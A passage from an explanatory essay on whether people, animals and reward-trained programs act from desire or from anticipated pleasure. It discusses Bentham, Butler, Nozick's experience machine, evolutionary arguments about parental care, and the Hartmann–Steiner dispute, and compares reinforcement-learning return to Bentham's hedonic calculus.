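# Desire or anticipated pleasure: what drives the choice of action in people, animals and reward-trained agents

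## What does it mean to act for pleasure, or from desire?

A theory of motivation explains why an agent does one thing rather than another. One family of these theories holds that people act to get pleasure and avoid pain, a view philosophers call psychological or motivational hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes it from ethical hedonism, the claim that only pleasure has worth. On a rival view, people want many particular things, such as food, knowledge, revenge or a friend's recovery, and pleasure mostly follows when they get them. The debate goes back at least to Aristippus, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. For most of its history it concerned humans, but psychologists later extended it to animals. Computer scientists now train programs with a numerical signal they call reward, which raises a similar question about what those programs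 pursue.

Both sides need a distinction between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, calls a desire instrumental if the agent has it only because she believes that satisfying it will help satisfy some other desire. Any desire that does not depend on such a belief is ultimate. A traveller who wants a bus ticket only to reach the coast has an instrumental desire for the ticket, and she stops wanting it once she hears that the buses are not running. An agent may have several ultimate desires, which may conflict. An instrumental desire may also become ultimate over time, as when someone takes up running to lose weight and ends up wanting to run for its own sake.

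In its strong form, motivational hedonism is the claim that every ultimate desire is for one's own pleasure or for the avoidance of one's own pain. A hedonist can accept that people want money and friends, as long as those desires are instrumental. In its weak form, it is the claim that pleasure and pain often or always have some influence on behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes the weak version as generally uncontroversial and of little use to philosophers. The dispute is about the strong version.

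### The balance account

The classic source is the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham, whose *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which "govern us in all we do". That claim is vague, but the fourth chapter lists the circumstances that make a pleasure or a pain count for more or less. For one person considering one feeling by itself, these are intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (nearness in time). To judge a whole act, Bentham adds fecundity (the chance that a pleasure will lead to further pleasures, or a pain to further pains) and purity (the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow). When the judgement concerns more than one person, he adds a seventh circumstance, extent, which is the number of people affected.

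Bentham's procedure for a single person is to list the pleasures and pains that an act seems likely to produce, both at first and later, then sum the pleasures and pains separately. He calls the difference the balance. The method presupposes that all pleasures and pains fit on one scale, whatever their source. In *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving*, the psychologist Karl Duncker (1941) quotes a passage from Kant as the keenest modern formulation of this hedonist position, although Kant was no hedonist about ethics. Kant argues that someone who cares only for enjoyment asks only how much of it there will be and for how long, just as someone who wants money to spend does not care whether the gold came from a mountain or from river sand.

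Bentham offered this calculation mainly as a way for legislators to judge the tendency of acts, and he did not expect anyone to carry it out before every decision. He did think that people act in line with it wherever they see their interest clearly. His example is an estate in land, which is worth more the longer the owner will hold it, the more certain he is to get it and the sooner he will get it. *The Greatest Happiness of the Greatest Number* (1830) makes a more general claim about human choice, which Bentham calls the principle of self-preference. It holds that in every act, each person does what he believes at that moment will contribute most to his own greatest happiness.

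Because the principle refers to the person's own view, it isn't refuted when someone steps under a shower expecting warmth and gets scalded. He still chose what looked best to him. Bentham did not always claim that the principle holds in every case. In the same text he also says that it holds for "the general tenor of life", and he concedes that for designing a constitution it would be enough if rulers preferred themselves in a bare majority of cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his commitment to the strong form eventually began to wane. As proof of the principle, he argues that if A had sole care of B's happiness and B had sole care of A's, and so on for everybody, the species would die out within months. This may show that people have to look after themselves, but it does not show that they do so by picking the largest sum of pleasure, since creatures that simply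 wanted food, warmth and safety would survive as well.

The balance account, stated without its qualifications, is the view that agents choose the act with the greatest anticipated net pleasure, meaning the total pleasure they expect from its consequences minus the total pain.

### The desire account

The psychologist William McDougall defended the opposing view under the name "hormic" psychology, from a Greek word for impulse. People strive for food, a mate, power, knowledge, revenge or the relief of someone else's suffering. In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, McDougall argued that this striving is primary and that pleasure and pain are incidental to it, though they may alter its course. His main evidence was that people sometimes begin and continue an action while clearly expecting more pain than pleasure from it.

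Duncker shortens the name to "hormism" and defines it as the theory that pleasure occurs when some striving succeeds, and displeasure when it fails. This theory concerns where pleasure comes from, whereas a desire account of action holds only that agents act on desires for particular objects, that anticipated net pleasure does not fix the strength of these desires, and that a desire drives action as long as it is strong enough to outweigh the drawbacks of acting on it. A defender may therefore grant that some pleasures arrive without any earlier desire, such as the pleasure of an unexpected scent. She may also grant that people want pleasure, among other things, for its own sake, and that it helps to keep an activity going once it has begun (as McDougall said). Bertrand Russell seems to have held a related position, that desires and emotions govern behaviour without necessarily making people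 want to maximise pleasure. Overskeid, in *Psychological Hedonism and the Nature of Motivation*, argues that the facts count against this position.

The two accounts usually predict the same behaviour, because people tend to expect to enjoy getting what they want. If the desire grows stronger while the expected feelings stay the same, the choice may change on the desire account but should not on the balance account. In practice it is hard to vary one without the other, because, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed, the prospect of attaining an end becomes more pleasant as the desire for it grows. In *Methods of Ethics*, he thought it a plain mistake to conclude that this prospective pleasure was what the person had wanted, since the desire had produced the pleasure.

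The disagreement is easier to see in the case of a smoker who lights a cigarette she doesn't expect to enjoy. Her throat is sore, she stopped liking the taste long ago, and she thinks she will regret it in ten minutes. A defender of the balance account will ask about craving. If going without is painful and the cigarette ends the pain, smoking it may leave her better off even if she doesn't enjoy it, in which case she has chosen as Bentham would predict.

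Sidgwick points out that aversion to the pain of an unsatisfied desire can push a person to satisfy the desire, but can equally push her to get rid of it. Duncker makes the same point about hunger. A person may eat only to stop the pangs, without any appetite and even with some disgust, and then tightening the belt would also help. Offering a smoker a lozenge that would end her craving and do nothing else would therefore test whether she smokes for relief. If she takes it as readily as she would the cigarette, she was probably after relief. If she knows the lozenge would end the craving just as well and still reaches for the cigarette, relief does not explain her choice.

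Suppose that she does reach for it, and that she expects nothing from smoking that would outweigh the sore throat and the regret. On the desire account, she smokes because she wants to and the want is strong enough. A defender of the balance account has to find some expectation of pleasure that she has overlooked, or else deny that such a smoker exists. That denial has some support. Garson reports, on the word of the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, that there appears to be no well-documented case in the neuroscientific literature of a person who strongly desires something while believing that it will bring no pleasure at all. Berridge's laboratory work separates the mechanisms of "wanting" and "liking", but it doesn't settle what people expect.

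### Pleasure as a feeling, and pleasure as whatever is wanted

A hedonist could answer the smoker example more quickly by insisting that the cigarette must have been pleasant to her in some sense, because she chose it. Sidgwick traces this move to an ambiguity in ordinary speech. To do something "as one pleases" is to do it voluntarily, which implies nothing about feelings. If "pleasant" just means whatever attracts the will, then people desire what is pleasant by definition, and no smoker or martyr could be a counterexample. John Stuart Mill came close to this when he wrote that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant were "two modes of naming the same psychological fact". But Mill also wanted careful self-observation to settle the matter, and Sidgwick remarks that it is hard to see what there would be to observe if denying the claim were a contradiction.

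Some definitions that mention the will avoid this defect. Herbert Spencer, whom Sidgwick quotes, defined pleasure as "a feeling which we seek to bring into consciousness and retain there". This makes every pleasure a feeling that we seek, but it does not imply that everything we seek is a feeling, so the smoker may still be seeking a cigarette.

Philosophers dispute what sort of feeling pleasure is, and whether it is a feeling at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) records that Sidgwick could find no felt quality common to all his pleasures, that Gilbert Ryle denied that pleasure was ever an episode of experience, and that Fred Feldman takes it to be an attitude that need not involve feeling. Shaver, in *Sidgwick on Pleasure*, reads Sidgwick as defining pleasures as feelings that appear desirable as feelings, rather than as feelings that someone in fact desires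 or that have some particular feel. The balance account is probably compatible with most outcomes of this debate, but it does require that we could in principle find out what pleasure an agent anticipates without first looking at what she chose.

The desire account must meet the same requirement. If the only evidence that the smoker's desire was strong is that she lit the cigarette, then "she acted on her strongest desire" is as empty as "she did what pleased her". We need some other sign of the desire's strength, such as how far she would walk in the rain to buy a packet.

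### Three claims about pleasure as a driver of action

Even if we understand pleasure as a feeling, "pleasure drives action" can mean several things, and Bentham's description of pain and pleasure as our two masters doesn't make clear which he meant.

Acting for pleasure may mean thinking of a future pleasure, or a pain to avoid, and acting for the sake of it. McDougall treats this as the traditional form of the doctrine. Garson calls it inferential hedonism, because every desire for something other than pleasure then rests on an inference that the thing will bring pleasure. If people work this way, a smoker who expects neither pleasure nor relief from a cigarette should not smoke it.

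Acting for pleasure may instead mean being moved by a thought that is pleasant now. A smoker pictures the flame and the first breath of smoke, finds the picture pleasant, and acts on it, even though she believes that the smoking itself will be unpleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Moritz Schlick for a view of this type, on which pleasure draws people toward ends that are pleasant to imagine rather than toward pleasure itself. McDougall's "hedonism of the present" is broader and covers any theory on which present pleasure or pain prompts all action, including action to prolong a pleasure already under way.

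Duncker doubted that the pleasantness of an imagined thing was a present pleasure. One man he questioned would have preferred any real strawberries that were at all pleasant to the most magnificent image of strawberries. An explorer dying of thirst desires water as strongly as anyone could desire anything, yet the thought of it is torture to him. Duncker conceded that the explorer might feel a faint pleasure in the image, masked by his bodily misery, and that people often enjoy looking forward to things. But he thought this enjoyment was an addition to the desire, and that the pleasantness of the imagined object was neither an actual feeling nor mere knowledge. If he was right, something about the thought of a cigarette may well attract the smoker, but it is not a pleasure she is feeling now.

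Finally, the phrase may mean that past pleasure shaped the desires people have today. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Leonard Troland held that pleasure "stamps in" the activity it accompanies, changing the brain so that the activity is more likely to recur in similar circumstances. McDougall calls this a "hedonism of the past". It easily explains the smoker, whose early cigarettes were enjoyable and left her with an inclination to smoke that has outlasted the enjoyment. Garson defends a related claim, that ultimate desires for all sorts of objects persist only through their association with pleasure.

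The claim that past pleasure caused a desire does not settle what the desire is for, so it is compatible with the desire account. A smoker may want a cigarette for its own sake, even if she wants it because of pleasures she had at nineteen. The balance account requires that she aim at future pleasure. The claim about past pleasure does not support that account, because a desire formed years ago may not match her present forecast of pleasure and pain. The claim about pleasant thoughts gives it little support either, since a thought can be much more pleasant than the results of acting on it.

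On the balance account, people aim at future pleasure, add it up across all the consequences, and always choose the largest total. Mill, whom Sidgwick quotes on this point, granted that people often choose a nearer good while knowing it to be the lesser one, and ruin their health for indulgences although they know health is worth more. Such people aim at pleasure but fail to maximise it. Others might not combine pleasure and displeasure into a single total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a hedonism with two separate sorts of motive, desires for pleasure and aversions to displeasure, from one with a single desire for the best or a sufficient net result. It also separates the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate people from Bentham's stronger claim that they determine what people do. Evidence of weak will or miscalculation could therefore refute the balance account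 without refuting motivational hedonism. Evidence that people sometimes act on an ultimate desire for something other than their own pleasure would refute both.

### Reward, return and value in a machine

"Reward" has two technical meanings, and neither is pleasure. In neuroscience, a reward is something an animal works for, such as a food pellet. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error, a reward is a number the program receives at each step. The designer might set it at +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and 0 for every other move.

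A single reward matters less than the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The value V of a situation s is the return that the agent expects from there:

V(s) = the expected sum of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at the next step and as 8.1 if it comes two steps after that. Actions have values in the same sense. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps the agent's situation to its action. Training adjusts the policy so that the return tends to rise.

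None of this implies that the program feels anything. The reward is a quantity in a calculation, and its sign is partly a matter of convention. If a task always lasts a hundred steps and every reward is negative, adding the same large constant to each reward makes them all positive. The ranking of policies doesn't change, because every return rises by the same amount. If negative rewards were pains and positive ones pleasures, this edit would turn suffering into enjoyment without changing what the best policy does. Some program might still have feelings, but we can't tell whether it does just from the presence of a reward signal.

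The calculation nevertheless has the same form as Bentham's. Sidgwick noted that a hedonist can treat pain as the negative quantity of pleasure, so that both enter one sum, and the return combines positive and negative rewards in the same way. The size of a reward corresponds to Bentham's intensity, and the number of steps over which rewards keep coming corresponds to duration. Certainty enters because the value is an expectation, in which unlikely rewards count for less, and γ accounts for propinquity. Fecundity and purity need no separate terms because the sum already includes the later rewards, good or bad, that an act leads to. Only extent has no counterpart, because the sum covers one agent's rewards. A program that estimates the value of each available action and takes the one with the highest value chooses as Bentham's chooser does, but with numbers in place of anticipated feelings.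 Many programs trained by reward instead act by running a policy that earlier rewards have shaped, without estimating any return. In that respect they are closer to Thorndike and Troland's picture of the smoker than to Bentham's.

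## Do the classic arguments show that we want things other than pleasure?

Philosophers have attacked motivational hedonism since at least the eighteenth century, mostly with examples that readers can check against their own experience. Most hedonists accept that people want food, fame or a friend's recovery as means to pleasure, so the arguments have to show that people want some of these things for their own sake.

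### Food and stones

The best-known argument comes from the English clergyman Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, which he first published in 1726. Butler distinguishes self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from "particular affections" such as hunger, ambition, revenge and love of one's neighbour, which aim at external things. To show that the affections do not aim at pleasure, he points out that nobody would enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone without a greater appetite for food. Tilley (2018), in *Butler’s Stone*, reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

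1. Some things give us pleasure because they fulfil a desire we already had for them, and would not please us otherwise.
2. Therefore, we sometimes desire the things themselves, as distinct from the pleasure they give.

The word "some" is needed because a cool breeze can please someone who had no desire for it.

The philosopher Elliott Sober (1992) objected that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. He and the biologist David Sloan Wilson repeated the objection in *Unto Others* (1998). If a friend tells someone who has never eaten an oyster that oysters are delicious, she may come to want one, eat it and enjoy it. Her pleasure may well depend on her having wanted the oyster, as Butler says, but she wanted it because she expected pleasure, so her desire for it was not an ultimate desire.

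The Scottish judge Henry Home, Lord Kames, had tried to close this gap in 1751. He argued that if a kind deed will gratify me only if I want to do it, I can't expect gratification until I want to do it, so that expectation can't be what made me want it. Tilley answers that people can expect pleasure from a thing before they want it, because someone they trust recommends it or because it resembles things they have enjoyed. They may also foresee that they will want it later, as when someone who isn't hungry books a table for the evening.

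Butler may have had a cruder opponent in mind, who holds that every desire is really a desire for pleasure. Tilley calls this view reductive hedonism and doubts that the argument refutes it either, since such a hedonist will read "a desire for a watch" as "a desire for the pleasure I connect with owning a watch" from the first premise onwards. But Tilley thinks the argument does remove one reason for believing in hedonism. People usually feel pleasure when they get what they want, and a hedonist can explain this by saying that they wanted pleasure all along and are good at predicting what will supply it. If Butler's premise is true, getting what we wanted is itself enough to explain much of the pleasure, whatever our reasons for wanting it. William James made a similar point about steamships, which always burn coal at sea but do not usually sail in order to burn it.

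### The pleasure of getting what one wants

Some hedonists use "pleasure" to mean only the satisfaction of a desire. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg attacked this version in *Psychological Egoism* (1958), an essay on the broader thesis that all ultimate desires are self-interested. A common argument for that thesis is that all my acts come from my own desires, so I must always be acting for myself. Butler had already answered that a man who ruins himself for revenge acts on his own desire, but what he desires is someone else's harm. If we call that self-love, we need another word for what moves a man who coolly calculates his own advantage.

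Feinberg's regress goes further:

1. Satisfaction is always the satisfaction of some desire.
2. Suppose that all desires are desires for satisfaction.
3. Then the desire that I want to satisfy is itself a desire for satisfaction, and so is the desire that this one refers to, and so on without end.
4. So no desire in the series is for anything definite, and nothing could count as satisfying it.
5. People do sometimes get satisfaction, so some desires must be for something else.

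A hedonist can avoid the regress by saying that pleasure is a feeling. The warmth of a bath can feel good to someone who had no earlier desire for it, and a desire for that feeling has a definite object. Feinberg distinguished agreeable sensations from satisfaction, and the regress works only against the theory that satisfaction is our only aim.

The hedonist might also apply the theory only to ultimate desires. On this version, people want satisfaction for its own sake and want food as a means to it. That stops the regress, but it doesn't explain why they want food in particular. If the satisfaction comes only from having wanted the thing, a person could get just as much by wanting to swallow a stone and swallowing it. Butler's example has more force here than it had against Sober's oyster-eater, because this hedonist cannot say that food feels better. Tilley mentions but doesn't pursue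 a similar reading, on which Butler is offering the best explanation of why some things please us more than others.

Feinberg also discusses a story in which Abraham Lincoln stopped a coach to rescue some piglets from a slough. Lincoln then told his companion that he had acted selfishly, because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there. Feinberg replies that the piglets could trouble Lincoln's peace of mind only if he cared what happened to them. But perhaps the squealing upset him as a scraping noise would, and he acted to make the feeling stop. We can't tell from the story which explanation is right. We would learn more if Lincoln could have calmed himself more easily, such as by driving out of earshot and forgetting about the piglets.

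### A pleasant thought and the thought of a pleasure

Whether we can tell the two cases apart from the inside depends on what we look for. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), grants that some universal relation may hold between pleasure and desire, and asks what that relation is. His example is a glass of port. The idea of drinking it may please him now and help to produce his desire, as the smoker's picture of her cigarette might, but such a pleasant thought is not yet the thought of a pleasure to come. The argument runs:

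1. A desire is for whatever the person has in mind to get.
2. Pleasure is therefore the object of a desire only if the person has a future pleasure in mind.
3. Someone may want port, and find the thought of it pleasant, without having any future pleasure in mind.
4. So someone may want port without wanting pleasure.

Moore was willing to grant that present pleasure is among the causes of every desire, but he doesn't need to. Duncker's thirsty explorer wants water even though the thought of it is torture.

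A hedonist will dispute the third premise. People do not always think about their reasons when they act. A commuter who walks to the station without thinking of her office is still going there to get to work, and the drinker may likewise expect enjoyment without dwelling on it. Moore thought hedonists had mistaken a cause of desire for its object. He may be right, but his third premise relies on introspection, and people who introspect disagree.

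### Does it matter that aiming at pleasure backfires?

The paradox of hedonism is the observation that people who keep their minds on their own pleasure tend to get less of it. Butler thought that a person could watch his own interest so steadily that he missed enjoyments within his reach, and compared this to over-fondness for a child, which does the child no good. Feinberg imagined a man with no curiosity, no love of nature, art or sport, and no concern for other people, who wants only to be happy. He would have nothing to be happy about. It is tempting to turn this into an argument about motives:

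1. People who want nothing but their own pleasure get little of it.
2. Many people get a good deal of pleasure.
3. So many people want something besides their own pleasure.

If "want" covers instrumental desires, a hedonist can accept the conclusion. If it means "want for its own sake", the first premise needs more support than the paradox provides. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep often stays awake, and the usual advice is to think about something else, but nobody concludes from this that he doesn't want to sleep. Sidgwick took the same view of pleasure. He thought the paradox makes the pursuit of pleasure "practically self-limiting", not futile. A sensible hedonist stops thinking about pleasure for a while because that is the best way to get it. On this reading, the paradox is about how to pursue pleasure and is no evidence of what people ultimately want.

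However, Sidgwick says he dwells on the conflict between wanting pleasure and wanting other things "only as a means of proving their essential distinctness". In his example, a player may sit down to a competitive game with no wish to win, looking only for an enjoyable contest, but to enjoy it fully she has to start wanting to win. If wanting to win were the same as wanting pleasure, she would hardly need to put one aside to feel the other.

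The player's wish to win may be ultimate, if only for an hour. It would be instrumental only if it rested on a belief that *winning* will get her something else she wants. But when she sat down, she believed that *trying* to win would be fun, even if she lost. A hedonist can answer that she would stop trying once the game became dull, but this shows only that pleasure keeps her wish going, not that pleasure is what she wishes for. A hedonist can also answer that she expects to enjoy winning too. If that expectation sustains her wish to win, the wish is instrumental, though she may not know whether it does.

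### The experience machine

Philosophers have therefore looked for cases in which a person has to choose between getting the pleasure and getting the object. Robert Nozick described the most famous of these in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In it, a machine could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You could choose a lifetime of experiences in advance, and once inside you would believe they were really happening. Nozick asked whether you would plug in, and he expected most people to refuse.

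He was mainly interested in what matters to us besides our experiences, but Garson treats the thought experiment as the best-known problem for the claim that all ultimate desires are for pleasure. As an argument about motives it has three premises:

1. The machine would give a person more pleasure than she expects from life outside it.
2. Anyone who wanted only her own pleasure for its own sake would therefore plug in.
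3. Some people would refuse, even though they accept the first premise.
4. So some people want something other than their own pleasure for its own sake.

One reply is that people do not really accept the first premise. They worry that the machine will break down or that its operators will abandon them, even though the story rules this out. Another is that the mere idea of plugging in horrifies people, and they refuse in order to escape that feeling. The second reply is what Brunero, discussing Sober and Wilson's work, calls an "internal reward" explanation, in which people are rewarded by a feeling that comes from the choice itself.

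The second reply barely helps the balance account. A few minutes of horror would weigh almost nothing against decades of pleasure, so someone who chose by anticipated net pleasure would plug in despite the horror, just as people put up with an injection. Motivational hedonism is harder to refute here, because someone who gives up a lifetime of enjoyment to avoid the horror may resemble the people Mill describes who ruin their health for a nearer good.

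In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine by mistake. They could return to their real lives, or stay connected and forget the conversation. When they were told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. When they were told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half chose to stay. When they were told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay.

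De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real, and that this status quo bias may account for many of the refusals in Nozick's version. That weakens the case for an ultimate desire for reality, but it doesn't show that the respondents were hedonists. The students who said they would leave without any information about life outside were giving up a machine described as built to provide pleasure for a life they knew nothing about. A hedonist has to say that they expected something better outside or didn't believe the description. The groups were small and the choices hypothetical, so the percentages are rough evidence at best, but they suggest that neither pleasure nor contact with reality determines the choice for everyone.

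Desires about the world after one's death pose a similar difficulty for psychological hedonism, and Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, regards them as especially problematic. A woman who saves money for her grandchildren to inherit will not be there to see them enjoy it. She may enjoy thinking about it now, but she would enjoy it just as much if she falsely believed she had provided for them. Suppose a pill would give her that false belief, and she could then spend the money on herself. If she refuses the pill, the pleasant belief was probably not all she wanted. A hedonist can again reply that the idea of deceiving herself distresses her, and can again be asked why such brief distress should outweigh everything the money would buy.

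### Parents who care directly

Sober and Wilson hoped that evolutionary theory might succeed where thought experiments had not. They ask what kind of motive natural selection would have given to parents:

1. Human children need help for many years, so natural selection has probably shaped the desires that lead parents to give it.
2. Selection could have made parents want their children's welfare for its own sake. Or it could have made them want only pleasure, and wired them to feel good when their children do well and bad when they do badly.
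3. Both designs were probably available to our ancestors, and neither takes more energy to run.
4. Direct concern is the more reliable design.
5. So selection probably gave parents direct concern, perhaps alongside a desire for pleasure.

The third premise is plausible if both designs use the same mechanisms for belief and desire and differ only in what the desires are about. As Garson notes, there is no reason to think that representing "you eat ice cream" takes more effort than representing "I eat ice cream".

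Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, accepts most of this but attacks the fourth premise, for which Sober and Wilson give several reasons. One is that a hedonist parent's distress will not follow perfectly from the belief that the child is in trouble. Another is that the parent's feelings must have the right strength, since the pleasure of seeing one's children do well has to exceed that of eating chocolate ice cream. Stich replies that fear works in the same way and has survived. The sight of a tiger has to frighten us much more than the thought of stubbing a toe as we run, and natural selection produced that difference. It did not replace fear with an ultimate desire to take protective action when in danger. He adds, crediting the philosopher Edouard Machery, that direct concern for the child would need tuning too, because it has to outweigh the parent's other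 ultimate desires.

Sober and Wilson also argue that a parent with both kinds of motive would have a backup if one failed. Stich answers that backups have drawbacks, and that evolution has often not produced them, even for organs as vital as the heart and liver.

He takes another reason more seriously. A hedonist parent helps because she believes that helping will make her feel better, or that she will feel bad if she doesn't. Evidence can undermine such a belief. After enough sleepless nights, she might conclude that she would feel no worse if she stopped looking after the baby, and she would then lose the desire to help. Sober and Wilson say that the desire would survive only if she were under "an unalterable illusion". A parent's direct concern for her baby does not depend on a belief about how she will feel.

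Stich replies that selection may have supplied the illusion. Some of the states that guide our thinking, which he calls sub-doxastic states, represent the world as beliefs do, but evidence hardly affects them and we usually cannot detect them by introspection. One example is the rules of grammar that speakers follow on Noam Chomsky's theory, since speakers can be quite mistaken about those rules and still follow them. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke propose that infants' assumptions about physical objects similarly persist in people who have learned a better theory. If "I will feel bad unless I help my child" were as resistant to evidence, a hedonist parent would help as reliably as one who cared about the child directly, and selection would favor neither.

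Garson thinks this narrows the gap without closing it. The hedonist parent needs an ultimate desire, a fixed assumption and an instrumental desire, while the other parent needs only an ultimate desire, so a mutation has more ways to break the hedonist system. Even a tiny difference in reliability can matter over many generations. His point is fair, but he assumes the two designs are otherwise equal, and nobody has measured either design.

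Selection also has to fix the right assumption. Suppose a parent is already distressed by her child's crying and assumes only that helping will end her distress. She has no reason to help if she can end it more easily by taking a sedative or going for a walk. The smoker's lozenge raised the same problem, and the psychologist Daniel Batson used the same contrast between helping and escaping in experiments that let people walk away from a stranger's suffering. To keep her with the child, selection would have to fix the stronger assumption that *nothing but* helping will spare her the pain. That assumption is often false, but Stich points out that false representations can improve fitness.

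A parent with that stronger assumption would be very hard to distinguish from one who loves her child for its own sake. She would keep helping however much evidence she had that helping made her miserable. Stich thinks it natural to classify her desire to help as instrumental, because it still serves her desire for pleasure. But if an instrumental desire is one that depends on a belief, and a sub-doxastic state is not quite a belief, her desire could just as well be called ultimate. The disagreement is then partly about how to use the words. Stich claims only that the evolutionary argument leaves open the possibility that parents are hedonists. Stich (2016) adds, in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, that ultimate concern for others may exist without having a purely evolutionary explanation.

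### What argument leaves open

Hedonists can always explain an apparent counterexample by supplying a motive that involves pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soldier who chooses a painful death to save his comrades. A hedonist may say that the soldier believed in a joyful afterlife or wanted half a second of a hero's pleasure. Being able to tell such a story is no evidence that it is true. Bringing all motives under one heading does not support hedonism either, because someone equally determined could describe every act as an attempt to survive or to live with integrity.

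As a last resort, the hedonist can say that agents aim at pleasure even when they are not conscious of it. Sidgwick admitted that this "would be difficult to disprove", since pleasure normally comes with getting what one wanted and he could see no clear method for going beyond what people report about their own minds. The thought experiments suggest separating the object from the pleasure to see which one people pursue, but readers have to imagine the result. Whether a real parent would take the sedative, or a real grandmother the pill, is a question of fact. So is how much pain either would accept to get what she wants, a question on which the German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann and his critic Rudolf Steiner disagreed.

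## Does the will weigh pain against pleasure, or against the strength of desire?

Hartmann and Steiner reached this question through a dispute about whether life is worth living. In the later nineteenth century, "pessimism" meant doubting that a human life is valuable to the person living it. Fox (2021), in *Existential Pessimism and Aesthetic Experience*, distinguishes a weak form, which holds that even the best possible human life falls short of happiness, from a strong form, which holds that even that life is not worth living. A pessimist who believes that pain outweighs pleasure has to explain why nearly everyone carries on living, and any explanation will involve a theory of what moves people to act.

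### Is wanting something already painful?

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer set out his pessimism in *The World as Will and Presentation* (1818). He believed that a blind striving, which he called the will, lies behind everything in nature, and that it shows itself most clearly in human desires. His reasoning about those desires goes roughly as follows:

1. People want something only when they feel the lack of it.
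2. Feeling a lack is painful, so wanting is painful for as long as it lasts.
3. Getting the thing ends the lack, and the pleasure consists only in this relief.
4. A new want soon follows, and if none does, boredom sets in, which is also painful.
5. So life swings between pain and boredom, with brief moments of relief.

He made an exception for the contemplation of art and nature, but thought few people were capable of it, and only for moments at a time. In his view, the best we can do is quiet the will altogether.

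The Austrian philosopher Rudolf Steiner, in *The Philosophy of Freedom* (1894), denies that wanting is painful in itself. If it were, he argues, wanting less would always be pleasant, yet people with nothing to strive for are bored and unhappy. He thinks a desire causes pain only when it turns out to be impossible to satisfy. Until then, people often enjoy the hope of satisfying it, and reaching the goal brings further pleasure.

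The argument from boredom isn't decisive, because Schopenhauer described boredom as an empty longing, which would make it another unsatisfied want. The argument from hope is better. Someone who books a July holiday in January spends six months wanting to be there, but it would be odd to say that she suffers all that time. Steiner also has a counterexample to the third step, in which a man is delighted to inherit money from a relative he had never heard of, although he had felt no want that the money relieved.

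A defender of the balance account could explain any action as an attempt at relief if every want were a pain. But if some wants are painless or even enjoyable, she has to show in each case that there was a pain to relieve.

### Hartmann's balance sheet

Eduard von Hartmann also thought that non-existence would be preferable to life, but he wanted to show this from experience. In a book published in 1869, he examined health, love, friendship, ambition, religion, art and science, and concluded that together they bring far more pain than pleasure. He denied that all pleasure is relief, since a good taste or a piece of music can please someone who lacked nothing beforehand. But he thought that several facts about pleasure and pain make the total negative.

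One is fatigue, which makes a long pleasure less enjoyable and a long pain harder to bear. Another is that much of our pleasure does come from the easing of pain, and is smaller than the pain it ends. Nobody would agree to be stretched on the rack for the pleasure of being let off it. People also notice a frustrated want at once but hardly notice the wants they satisfy every day, so health, youth, freedom and a sufficient income bring them only to the zero point between pleasure and pain. Finally, Hartmann doubted that a pleasure cancels a pain of the same size. He would choose silence over five minutes of discords followed by five minutes of fine music, even if the pleasure seemed equal to the pain. He concluded that the pleasure has to be larger than the pain by some factor.

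Many people would say that their lives contain more pleasure than pain. Hartmann replied that people remember pleasant impressions and forget unpleasant ones, that hope makes the future look better, and that vanity makes people claim to be happier than they are. Each person is the only judge of what he feels, but he can still add it up wrongly. Steiner compares someone who is told that his life contains more pain than pleasure, but doesn't feel that it does, to a merchant who can't find the loss his accountant reports anywhere in the business and tells him to redo the calculation.

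Steiner also objects that this way of reasoning leaves out pleasures that rest on illusions, such as an ambitious man's joy in the applause of people whose opinion is worthless. That would be like recording only a quarter of a toy factory's profits because it makes only playthings. The comparison is good, but it doesn't quite fit Hartmann, who held that a pleasure based on an illusion counts in full for as long as someone feels it. He worried that such pleasures would disappear as people became more intelligent.

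Even if Hartmann's total is right, it is not evidence against the balance account, which concerns only anticipated pleasure and pain. Hartmann himself thought that strong instincts constantly lead people to expect more pleasure than they get. Steiner overlooks this explanation when he argues from the fact that very few people give up on life. He infers that either pain does not outweigh pleasure or people do not decide whether to go on living by the quantity of each. But people might decide by those quantities and misjudge them.

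### Would a proven deficit change anything?

Steiner's more important claim is that correct figures for pleasure and pain would make no difference to the will. He accepts that we can compare pleasures and pains at least roughly, since each has an intensity and a duration. We know, for example, whether a good cigar or a good joke entertained us more. But a pessimist who infers from a surplus of pain that life is worthless is "making a calculation that in real life is never made". People compare the pain with the intensity of their desire, and they carry on for as long as the desire is stronger than the hindering effect of the pain. A woman who wants a child considers whether she wants it enough to bear the pains of pregnancy and birth, rather than subtracting those pains from the pleasure of having the child.

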